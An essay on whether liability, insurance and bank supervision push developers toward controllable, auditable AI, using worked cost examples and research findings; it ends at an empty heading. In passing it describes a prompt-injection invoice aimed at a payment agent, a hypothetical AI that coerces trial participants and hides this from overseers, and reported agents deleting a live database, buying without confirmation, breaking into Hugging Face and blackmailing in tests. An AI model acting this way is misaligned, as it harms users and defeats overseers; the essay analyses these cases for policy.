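# Whether Liability and Regulation Create Demand for Controllable and Auditable AI

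## How a legal duty could change what an AI developer trains

Several bodies of law impose costs when artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail in ways nobody can control or reconstruct. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, the European Union's AI Act sets engineering and record-keeping duties for certain uses, and banking and medical regulators examine the software that the firms they oversee rely on. Some people expect firms facing these costs to pay for AI that stays within its limits and leaves a usable record, and expect the companies that train AI to supply it. Others expect the money to go to lawyers, consultants and makers of add-on software, leaving the models much as they would have been. The dispute is mostly about frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models.

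### A bank, an agent and an examiner

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay its customers' bills, up to $5,000 at a time. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks through other software. The agent sends $3,000 to the wrong company. The bank refunds the customer, and months later an examiner asks what the agent did, who instructed it, and what should have stopped it.

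In the United States, that examiner might come from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which the federal government now calls "Super Intelligence". OCC (2026) covers payments and suggests that controls grow with the consequences of a failure, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may write down before it switches on such an agent: what the agent is and isn't for, who may invoke it, which data it may reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory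 Framework* (2026) adds that banks should consider keeping records good enough to reconstruct the agent's significant actions.

Examiners had begun asking about this before the framework came out. In October 2026, two people told Reuters that US regulators were questioning banks about the limits on their AI agents, how the agents' decisions are audited and how the agents can be shut down. Khaleej Times carried the report as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

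Four properties would help the bank answer.

- Controllability is how reliably a system stays within the instructions, permissions and limits that people set for it, and whether they can stop or correct it. The agent that may pay $5,000 stops and asks at $5,001, every time.
- Robustness is how well performance holds under unusual, erroneous or hostile inputs. An invoice with hidden text telling the agent to pay a different account (an attack known as prompt injection) does not change where the money goes.
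- Logging is the keeping of a record as the system runs. The bank can pull up the customer's request, the version of the model, the documents the agent read and each command it issued.
- Interpretability covers methods for finding out from a model's internal workings why it produced an output. A researcher examines the model's internal activity and establishes that the agent confused two suppliers with similar names.

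Auditability means that an outsider can establish afterwards what a system did, with which version and inputs, and under whose authority. Logging provides most of this information, but even a complete log may not show why an agent made a payment. Asking the agent may not reveal the reason either, because its explanation is another output of the same model and may not match the computation that led to the payment.

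A bank or a developer can seek these properties through model-level or system-level measures. Model-level measures change the model through training, for instance on thousands of poisoned invoices until it ignores their hidden text. System-level measures leave the model unchanged and add filters, logs, permissions and human reviews around it. Charles Schwab, the US broker, is building a system-level measure for the outside agents that its clients use. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Schwab's permissions will let those agents read balances but not move money. This restriction hardly depends on how well the model behaves.

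Locks such as spending caps work when someone can describe the forbidden act in advance. The $3,000 payment was a permitted type of action and under the limit, but it went to the wrong payee, so a cap would not have stopped it. A clerk who approves every payment might have caught it, but the bank would have to pay the clerk. A better model could therefore still help, and how much it would help is a large part of the dispute. The four properties also differ in who can supply them. Almost any competent software firm can build logging, but interpretability requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a closed model over the internet does not have.

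### The chain from a rule to a training run

Law changes how a developer trains a model only if five things happen in order. A rule or a court creates a cost, someone bears that cost, that party is willing to pay to reduce it, the payment goes to the model's developer, and the developer trains differently because of it.

A rule that nobody enforces creates little cost, and American bank supervision in 2026 shows how soft the rules on AI can be at the start. The OCC's framework for AI sets no enforceable standards, as Morrison Foerster notes. The agency's general guidance on checking models, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI and states that banks will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the banking agencies to withdraw recent policies that, in her view, curb examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's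 *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. However, laws on fair lending and consumer disclosure apply in the same way when a bank uses AI, as Steptoe points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Companies can also face large penalties without a rule about AI. In 2024, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling Bank around €34 million over weak controls on financial crime, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026).

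Nobody has settled who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake with a payment. Bank of America is limiting outside agents' access to customers' deposits while it works out who is ultimately liable for a payment that an AI authorises, The Paypers reports in *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). Other banks are rewriting their user agreements to make customers liable for what their agents do, according to The Business Times in *AI agents not something to be ‘let loose’ on customers’ life savings*. If that practice spreads, liability will put much less pressure on developers to change how they train models, because thousands of depositors with small, scattered losses are in no position to bargain with a developer, whereas a large bank might be.

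A party that bears the cost of errors may also find it cheaper to accept them than to prevent them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes a million payments a year, one in 10,000 goes wrong, and each mistake costs the bank $500 to fix, for a total of $50,000 a year. A model that halves the error rate would save the bank $25,000 a year, so that is the most the bank would pay per year for those savings. If an approval screen halves the error rate for $10,000, the bank would buy the screen instead. US agencies have proposed guidance under which banks may accept some remaining risk from outside suppliers where removing it is impractical (The Paypers, *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, 2026).

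A bank can also refuse the technology. Gulf News's *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase restricted outside agents when nobody had confirmed a customer loss from them. This may partly reflect demand for controllable agents, since Bank of America is also working with agent providers so that customers can trace any funds an agent moves. But banks also have a motive to protect deposits that pay no interest, because agents could move that cash into accounts that do. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, the three largest holders that The Paypers discusses, have $1.6 trillion in such deposits. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Even perfectly controllable agents would threaten those deposits just as much, perhaps more.

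A buyer willing to pay for controllable and auditable AI may still spend the money on something other than model training. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), advises banks to write an agent's authority into the contract, with boundaries specific enough to test and a precise threshold at which the agent must ask a person. This is sensible advice, but the money spent on it goes first to lawyers. Mastercard and Google have built Verifiable Intent, which records a user's original instructions and passes them along the payment network with the transaction, so that the parties can later work out who is liable. Although Google is a frontier developer, such a record doesn't require anyone to change how they train a model. The bank Starling now has an agent that investigates suspicious transactions and produces its own audit trail. Starling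 has not disclosed whether the agent runs on another company's language model, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer earned anything from the bank's need for records.

Finally, a developer can sell to a bank without changing how it trains its model. It might instead offer better logs, sign an indemnity, or let the bank keep its application on one dated version of the model (version pinning). One model usually serves banks, programmers and schoolchildren, so what banks want from training competes with what other users want. Sharing a model can also help, because a change the developer makes for banks reaches its other customers.

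The buyer also has to be able to tell which model is more reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent oversteps its authority less than once in 10,000 tries takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use. A bank that cannot run such a test, or trust someone else's, has little reason to pay more for the better model. Some of the change would also have happened without the law, because programmers want obedient agents as much as bankers do. Where a developer would have trained for obedience to satisfy programmers, that training is not an effect of the law.

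### Buyers and defendants

The bank's case is an example of the buyer route, in which customers with legal duties pay a developer for a property that helps them meet those duties, even if the law doesn't apply to the developer. The OCC wrote its framework for its own examiners, but Mayer Brown advises companies that sell AI models to banks to take note of it, because banks may measure their suppliers' contracts and practices against what they have to show those examiners.

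In the defendant route, the developer itself faces a lawsuit or a regulator. This route doesn't depend on willing buyers, because the developer already bears the cost and needs only to find the cheapest way to reduce it. That may be a filter, a warning label, an age limit or a change in training. The route can still fail if a claimant cannot prove what caused the harm, the case settles without establishing anything, or an insurer absorbs the loss at a premium that does not depend on how the model behaves.

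A buyer can specify testable requirements in advance. A developer usually learns from a damages award only that something went wrong and how much it cost, and has to work out the remedy itself. Contracts can combine buyers' requirements with liability. National Law Review advises banks to negotiate audit rights and the allocation of liability with their AI suppliers. A supplier that accepts liability for its model's errors has the same incentives as a defendant, even if the injured customer never sues it.

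### Why the order of inventions might matter

Banks will probably get most of what they want from AI eventually, but the law could still matter by bringing some of it sooner. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes relative timing, uses low-emission energy as its main example, and lists technology regulation among the policies the idea might inform. By this reasoning, it would be better if methods for limiting and auditing AI agents matured before banks, hospitals and power companies depended on agents, because repairs after that point are slower and the failures in the meantime are larger.

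Commercial demand decides much of what gets built first. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, though he thought people could influence its pace and perhaps whether it arrives before or after other technologies. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) disagrees in part, arguing in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that commercial potential is not fixed. His example is nuclear power, where public opposition made some designs too expensive to pursue. By that reasoning, liability makes controllable systems relatively more profitable by raising the cost of selling uncontrollable ones.

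Nielsen also doubts that anyone can reliably sort technologies into safe and dangerous, and this doubt applies fairly strongly to agents. A bank will trust a more controllable agent with more money, so legal demand for control could speed up the spread of autonomous agents as well as the means of restraining them. The order in which they arrive would change only if that demand sped up the restraints more.

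### Where the views part

Optimists and sceptics can agree that law would have to work through this chain, but they disagree about whether the chain holds. Five questions cover most of the disagreement.

- Do the rules ask for properties of the model, or for documents about it? *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, sets out a trade-off. Detailed rules give firms more legal certainty but little incentive to find new ways of complying. A rule that says "keep a log" gets a log. A broad duty to keep an agent under control leaves room for a better model, but the buyer cannot be sure beforehand what will satisfy the examiner.
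- Do lawsuits and insurers reward those properties? A court could treat a good safety record as a defence, or ignore it. An insurer could charge less for a controllable system, or exclude AI from the policy altogether.
- Will regulated buyers refuse models that lack them? A bank that complains about missing audit records and then signs anyway has given the developer no reason to change.
- Can outsiders supply them? If a software vendor can put enough control around an ordinary model, the developer need not do anything.
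- Is the money large enough? What counts is the extra that regulated buyers would pay for the property, over and above the price of the same model without it, set against what the developer earns from everyone else.

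## The case that legal exposure makes controllable models worth paying for

People who expect legal costs to change how developers train models usually start with an externality, a cost that a company imposes on others and doesn't pay itself. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that frontier developers create risks, some of them catastrophic, that fall mostly on other people. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, can make the developer pay for the harm. Weil thinks developers are better able than regulators to find cheap ways of preventing accidents.

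### What a developer would spend

Let x be what the developer spends on safety, p(x) the chance of a serious accident given that spending, and L the damages it expects to pay if one happens. The developer chooses x to minimize its total expected cost, x + p(x)L. It stops spending when another dollar on safety would reduce expected damages by less than a dollar.

As an invented example, suppose a developer that spends x million dollars on control has a p(x) = 0.02·exp(−x/20) chance of an accident, and that an accident would lead to damages L of $5 billion. If the developer spends nothing, the chance is 2% and expected damages are $100 million. Every $14 million or so of spending halves the chance. The first million cuts it by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saves nearly $5 million in expected damages. Each later million saves less, and at x = 20·ln 5, or about $32 million, an extra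 dollar of spending saves only a dollar. The chance of an accident is then 0.4%, and the total expected cost, including the spending, is about $52 million instead of $100 million.

If the developer expects to pay only $1 billion, the first million spent saves slightly less than $1 million and each later million saves even less, so the best x is zero.

| Damages the developer expects to pay | Best safety spending | Chance of an accident |
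|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or less | nothing | 2% |
| $2.5 billion | $18 million | 0.8% |
| $5 billion | $32 million | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | $60 million | 0.1% |

The victims might lose $5 billion in all four cases, but the developer may expect to pay only $1 billion, either because that is all it has or because claimants who can't prove what caused their losses recover a fifth of them. Solvency and enforcement therefore affect the result as much as the size of the harm does. The sharp cut-off comes from the curve I have assumed. If the first million bought five times as much safety, a developer would spend it whenever it expected to pay more than $200 million, so weak liability can still lead developers to make cheap fixes, though not to fund expensive research.

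### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has, so damages beyond its assets give it no further reason to be careful. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it could owe more than it can pay, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in the 1980s. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines whether frontier developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. It was less certain that OpenAI and Anthropic could. Their value lay mostly in software and in staff who could leave, so they would have had to raise the money from investors, who might have withdrawn instead. Both companies have since grown several times over and could probably pay more today.

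However, some of the harms that worry Weil are far larger than $20 billion. On the invented curve, a developer facing a $1 trillion catastrophe would spend $138 million on safety if it had to pay in full, but only $60 million if it could pay no more than $20 billion. A small effect works in the other direction, because precautions cost a company near insolvency a little less than their price. If an accident happened, its victims would have taken that money anyway. With a 2% chance of an accident the discount is only about 2%, and Trout notes that it matters less for rarer accidents. Studies of environmental liability that he reviews find strong evidence that companies take less care when they couldn't pay for the damage.

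### Charging for catastrophes that did not happen

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, by having courts award punitive damages on top of compensation when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been much worse. In his example, a system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, and each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

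The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. CP is that plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average EP across all compensable harms. If a precaution halves both the plaintiff's expected harm and the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If the same precaution cuts the catastrophic risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2.

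If the developer in the example barred its system from recruiting patients and left the model deceptive, compensation would fall, but N, by far the larger part of the bill, would not. Training the model to be honest would reduce both. However, Weil concedes in a discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a developer that suppressed every small failure would never face the punitive award, even if the catastrophic risk remained.

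The scheme also depends on small failures being fairly likely. Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. If the drug trial had only a 2% chance of going wrong in this way, a $2 billion award would mean an expected payment of just $40 million. Raising the expected payment to $2 billion would take an award of $100 billion, which the company might not have. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly when decision-makers expect few warning shots.

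American law doesn't currently allow this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, judges are wary of awards many times the compensation (200 times, in the drug trial), and no precedent bases an award on a disaster that never occurred. Weil thinks change is more likely to come from legislation than from the courts. He also wants strict liability for dangerous AI, so that a victim needn't prove that the developer was careless. Strict liability would reward a developer for finding a reliable way to control very capable systems. Nobody has established one yet, so under the ordinary negligence standard a developer can avoid liability without one by following established good practice.

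Badly designed strict liability could leave a developer that adds a safety feature worse off in court than one that adds nothing. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, describes this problem as a "perfection tax". Developers write safety features as goals, such as "do not crash", so a court could treat every crash as a departure from the intended design, and so as a malfunction. Geistfeld would avoid this by asking what consumers expect after an adequate warning, since they don't expect a product to remove every danger.

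Some harms leave no one who could sue. Weil gives political disinformation as one example. In another, a developer publishes a model that its rivals learn from, the whole industry speeds up, and someone else's system eventually causes an accident. In these cases L and the best x are both zero, whatever the developer's assets.

### Insurers and customers

Compulsory insurance is another way to deal with insolvency. Suppose the company with $1 billion must carry $5 billion of cover. On the invented curve, a fair premium is $100 million a year if the company spends nothing on safety and $20 million if it spends $32 million, so the company has the same reason to spend as one that could pay the whole $5 billion. This works only if the insurer can tell a safe developer from a careless one. Otherwise it must charge both the same premium, and the reason to spend disappears.

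Auditable systems should therefore cost less to insure. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects insurers to charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, a surcharge he calls "a tax on opacity and misalignment". *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, similarly argues that insurers need documented, auditable facts about a system before they can tie premiums to safety practices. But many insurers are currently backing away from AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

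The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that develops AI standards, audits and risk models for insurers, thinks demand can grow without compulsion. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that "to win enterprise contracts, vendors need insurance", and that to get insurance they must adopt the safeguards insurers require. All three have a stake in the answer, since Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout works with it. They point to Microsoft, which promised in late 2023 to cover customers' copyright losses from its AI tools. Within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises, and smaller vendors bought insurance so that they could too. This is decent evidence that business customers will demand legal protection. It is weaker evidence that they will demand changes in how models are trained, because a vendor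 can keep a promise to cover copyright claims by paying for lawyers and damages.

In his longer paper, Trout finds that insurance adds little where an accident hurts the developer's own customers, because customers already push for safety when they can see it. He thinks insurers could improve matters much more where a catastrophe hurts outsiders, but that they are unlikely to do so unless legislators require the cover. Weil makes a similar distinction. He argues that product testing works for toasters because the buyer is usually the person the toaster might burn, whereas a rogue model might attack a company that has no dealings with its developer or user. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and no customer's purchasing standards would have protected it.

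Advocates can therefore expect banks to pay for agents that don't lose the bank's money, but advocates need courts or compulsory insurance to create demand for agents that don't harm strangers.

### Why the money might reach the model

The argument so far gives no reason to prefer training over filters, and most of the precautions Weil (2026) lists (security against model theft, stronger containment, closer monitoring of agents) do not change the model itself. Advocates need a separate reason to think that changes to the model will be worth buying.

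One reason is that agents take many actions on each job, so even rare failures add up. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions on a job, attempts something harmful once in every 100 actions, and works behind a filter that catches 90% of those attempts. If the attempts and the filter's misses are independent, a harmful action will get through on about 18% of jobs. Training that makes harmful attempts ten times rarer cuts this to about 2% with the same filter. A filter that caught 99% of attempts would do as well with the old model, but it is hard to build one for open-ended work, where the harm may lie in a series of steps that are each permitted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a related worry about deliberate attacks in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model past its filters, and that developers can discover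 them only by trial. He thinks researchers might be able to block such tricks systematically if they could look inside the model.

Amodei also makes the most direct commercial case, arguing that companies leave AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because they can't set firm limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He calls opacity "literally a legal blocker" in some uses, such as mortgage decisions, which lenders must by law be able to explain. He says Anthropic will therefore try to sell interpretability, especially in industries that particularly value explanations, and advises competitors who dislike this to invest in it themselves. A bank that rents a closed model can't inspect its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, so it would have to pay the developer for interpretability work.

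Amodei gives no estimate of what this market is worth. A lender that must explain its decisions can also use a simple scoring formula, so it would pay for an interpretable language model only if the model improved its lending decisions, and only as much as that improvement was worth. Such models were also some way off when he wrote. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model but thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei opposed a legal requirement to use such methods because it wasn't yet clear what a law should specify. He preferred that governments make companies disclose their safety practices.

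A developer can also spread the cost of training over many customers. In the earlier example, a model that halved payment errors was worth at most $25,000 a year to one bank, too little to pay for a training run. Two thousand such banks could together pay up to $50 million, or only $20 million if each could buy the $10,000 approval screen instead.

The same economies might lead companies to follow one jurisdiction's rules worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". A company that has built a version of its product to satisfy the EU may find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere than to maintain two. This is more likely when the two versions would have to diverge early in development, such as during training. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, written when the EU AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and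 Anderljung (2022) suggested that developers of general-purpose models might choose to meet some EU requirements by default, so that products built on those models would comply.

They expected the effect to be strong for medical devices and for requirements on accuracy and robustness, and weaker for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also expected record-keeping to spread, though a developer can turn on logging only for European customers without training a separate model.

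## The case that compliance is bought outside the model

Sceptics can agree that legal exposure makes companies spend money and still doubt that the spending changes how anyone trains a model. Paperwork may be enough to satisfy the law, or ordinary customers may already be paying for the improvements the law would encourage. Companies may also expect the legal duty to be postponed and wait to spend anything.

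### When a policy counts as compliance

American civil rights law forbids employers to discriminate but leaves open much of what they must do to comply. The sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) argues in *Working Law* that employers settled this themselves and that judges then accepted their answer. Personnel managers and lawyers warn employers about lawsuits and recommend protections such as a written policy, an equal-opportunity officer and an internal grievance procedure. Employers copy one another until most large firms have all three. Managers run these structures with their own aims in mind, so a complaint about discrimination may be treated as a personality clash to smooth over. When an employee sues, the employer points to its procedure. Judges can check whether a firm has a procedure more easily than whether it discriminates, and courts gradually come to treat the procedure as compliance.

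Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because the organizations a law regulates end up shaping what the law means. In 1998, for example, the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures they provided.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman (2020) describes the same process in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, for which he interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at companies that sell compliance software. He argues that people mistake trainings, audits and paper trails for obedience to privacy law. He gives the example of settlements in which the US Federal Trade Commission requires a company's encryption to match "industry standards", so that the regulated industry helps decide what the settlement requires.

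Edelman identifies three conditions that favour this outcome: vague law, no clear measure of results, and professionals who interpret the law for companies. AI agents currently meet all three. Rules require "appropriate" or "reasonable" control, there is no agreed measure of how controllable an agent is, and law firms and consultants already advise banks on what to write down. After the $3,000 payment to the wrong company, the bank could show its examiner an approved-use policy, the minutes of a risk committee and a training certificate. If the examiner accepts them, the bank has no reason to ask for a better model.

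A test score can be just as symbolic as a policy. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to say whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe record and is right 53% of the time. This gives it 0.69 on the benchmark's headline measure, the harmonic mean of those two rates. It scored higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A buyer who asked only for the headline score would have preferred the program to those five models.

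*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) tries to avoid this by proposing that banks and other financial firms make falsifiable claims about a deployed agent, which lapse when the system changes. The first level of assurance is an inventory of the firm's claims, followed by testing in the firm's own environment and then independent verification. Edelman's account suggests that many firms will stop at the first level unless an examiner insists on the others.

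If she is right about AI too, regulated firms will hire staff, write policies and buy audits, but their agents will exceed their authority about as often as anyone else's agents running on the same models. Weil's account of liability suggests instead that the firms with the most to lose will ask developers for measured error rates and pay more for lower ones.

Some scholars think this is too bleak. Daniel Solove, who interviewed Waldman for TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, thinks many privacy laws and programmes do some good, though he accepts they have serious shortcomings. Similarly, *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers' versions of legal duties in employment are not always harmful. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) examines the conditions under which symbolic structures might work.

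Advocates of liability argue, fairly convincingly, that a compliance policy protects a company only until someone compares it with what happened. In an American civil suit, the claimant can use a process called discovery to make the company hand over logs, test results and internal messages. If a bank requires its AI agent to get a person's approval for payments above $5,000, and the logs show a $9,000 payment that nobody approved, the rule will hurt the bank. A missing payment is also easier to prove than discrimination, which often depends on a manager's motives, because the amount is recorded in an account.

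Agents have already failed in ways that no policy could hide. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

I think this reply rebuts the claim that paperwork will be enough, but it does little to show that companies will spend the money on training. Replit responded to the deletion by automatically separating test databases from live ones, which is a safeguard outside the model. Discovery also happens only if a lawsuit gets that far, and few people will sue over $3,000.

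### What ordinary customers already pay for

No law required the most important change so far in how developers train models to follow instructions, which was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Some critics thought Paul Christiano's work on RLHF at OpenAI, from 2017 until early 2021, had hastened dangerous AI by making models more useful. Christiano responded that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially, unless cruder methods worked as well.

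Oliver Habryka, one of the critics, replied that RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. A legal duty would add little in either case, because customers were already paying a lot for a change to the model if Habryka is right, and the change was coming anyway if Christiano is right.

But Christiano's history also gives the advocates some support. His team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, because its members wanted to get started on harder safety problems. Ordinary demand might have produced RLHF eventually, but people with another motive produced it sooner, and a legal duty could likewise speed up the development of other properties.

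In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave the sceptics broader evidence. They scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and combined the results into one capability score for each model. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks. In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models tended to do better on the safety benchmark.

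| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) | −28% to −43% |
| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied tracked capability closely. They warned that developers could present a bigger model as a safer one, which they call safetywashing. Sceptics about legal demand take the same result to mean that a bank waiting for next year's model will get a more truthful one without paying extra. But the result doesn't extend to the other half of the benchmarks. The study also left out transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about auditability.

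Later work mostly agrees that general capability is a poor guide to whether an agent will stay within its limits.

- *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety.
- *FORTIS* (2026) gave models documents that stated in plain language what they were permitted to do. Larger models did not reliably keep to them.
- *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compared 18 open models of very different sizes that plan actions in the physical world. The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the measure of safety awareness only from 37.6% to 56.9%.
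- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses human-rights scenarios, found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 slightly worsened the score for avoiding harm.

Some evidence points the other way. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested six models as agents and found that the more capable ones were generally safer, with the leaders averaging 71 to 75 and the weakest 63 to 68. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear, than the smaller one, but in Gemini 3.0 the larger model was slightly less sycophantic. User complaints, lawsuits and Google's own research could each explain the change.

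The answer may therefore depend on the risk. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) models the effort needed to hold a risk at a fixed level as aN^α, where N measures the model's size or capability. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. For one kind of attack on small classifiers, Canale estimated α at 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much defensive training. For sycophancy in open models, the estimate was 0.89, too close to 1 to tell whether scale helps. Canale makes no claim about frontier models. But where α is well below 1, safety training becomes a smaller share of a developer's budget as models grow, and developers are more likely to do it unprompted.

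I think Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that buyers can still choose a safer model. Among about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025, those with more academic knowledge did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when they enlarged the group to 40 models, so more knowledgeable models may not be less safe overall. However, models with similar knowledge still differed a lot in safety depending on who had made them. The samples were small, but this suggests that developers' choices affect safety and that buyers could reward safer choices.

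Ordinary customers also miss some of the failures an examiner would care about, and they won't pay to remove errors they don't notice. RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the person judging it, and Christiano accepts that some outputs look fine but are bad.

On the other hand, customers often notice unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues report that it was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people. They tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. One of their measures is consistency, which for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. They also found that the leading developers' models clustered together, which they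 interpret as an industry-wide plateau.

If nearly everyone wants more reliable agents and nobody has managed to build them, the obstacle may be a lack of knowledge rather than money, and extra money from banks would then achieve little. Advocates could reply that ordinary customers want an agent that usually works, whereas banks also want one that fails the same way each time and leaves a record they can check. If ordinary demand drives progress, models should improve at the same pace whether or not a legal deadline is near, and the gains should be in things every customer notices. A legal effect would appear as faster progress on repeatable behaviour and usable records, which most customers rarely ask for.

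### Waiting for a duty that may not come

A company that expects a rule to be delayed has a reason to wait even if it thinks the rule is sensible and will eventually take effect. The reasoning comes from the economics of investment. Ben Bernanke argued in 1983 that uncertainty makes it worth waiting for more information when a firm can't undo an investment, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a general theory of the value of waiting.

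Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of 2,000 banks could pay $25,000 extra this year for a model that meets a duty due next year. A bank that waits must spend $40,000 to catch up in a hurry if the duty arrives on time. Buying early makes sense only if the bank thinks the chance of that is above 62.5% (25,000 ÷ 40,000). If every bank puts the chance at 90%, they all buy and the developer earns an extra $50 million. If a postponement lowers their estimate to 50%, none buys. Real banks would differ, so orders would fall more gradually.

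Banks and their suppliers have reason for such doubts. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, and American bank supervisors have loosened their guidance on checking models.

The effect is worse for training than for add-on software. A bank can install a filter or buy a policy template within weeks, so it loses little by waiting. A developer has to plan a training run long before it can sell the result, so it would be planning while its customers are holding off. Waiting can also cause further delay, because a regulator that finds nobody ready has a reason to postpone again.

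Under this argument, purchases should cluster just before deadlines, drop when a deadline moves, and favour whatever companies can install quickly. If the advocates are right, spending should depend more on how much a company stands to lose than on when deadlines fall.

The length of the delay matters less than whether buyers believe the new date. A duty in 2028 that everyone expects to be enforced could create more demand for trained-in control than a duty in 2026 that nobody takes seriously, because developers would have time to respond. If catching up late cost $100,000 instead of $40,000, the banks in the example would buy early whenever the chance was above 25%.

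Advocates also point out that ordinary liability has no start date to postpone, since a customer who loses money to an agent today can sue under existing law. A bank can't record later what its agent did this year, so a bank that expects to defend itself in 2028 has a reason to start keeping records now. But it can keep those records without changing the model.

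## What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems, and who can supply it

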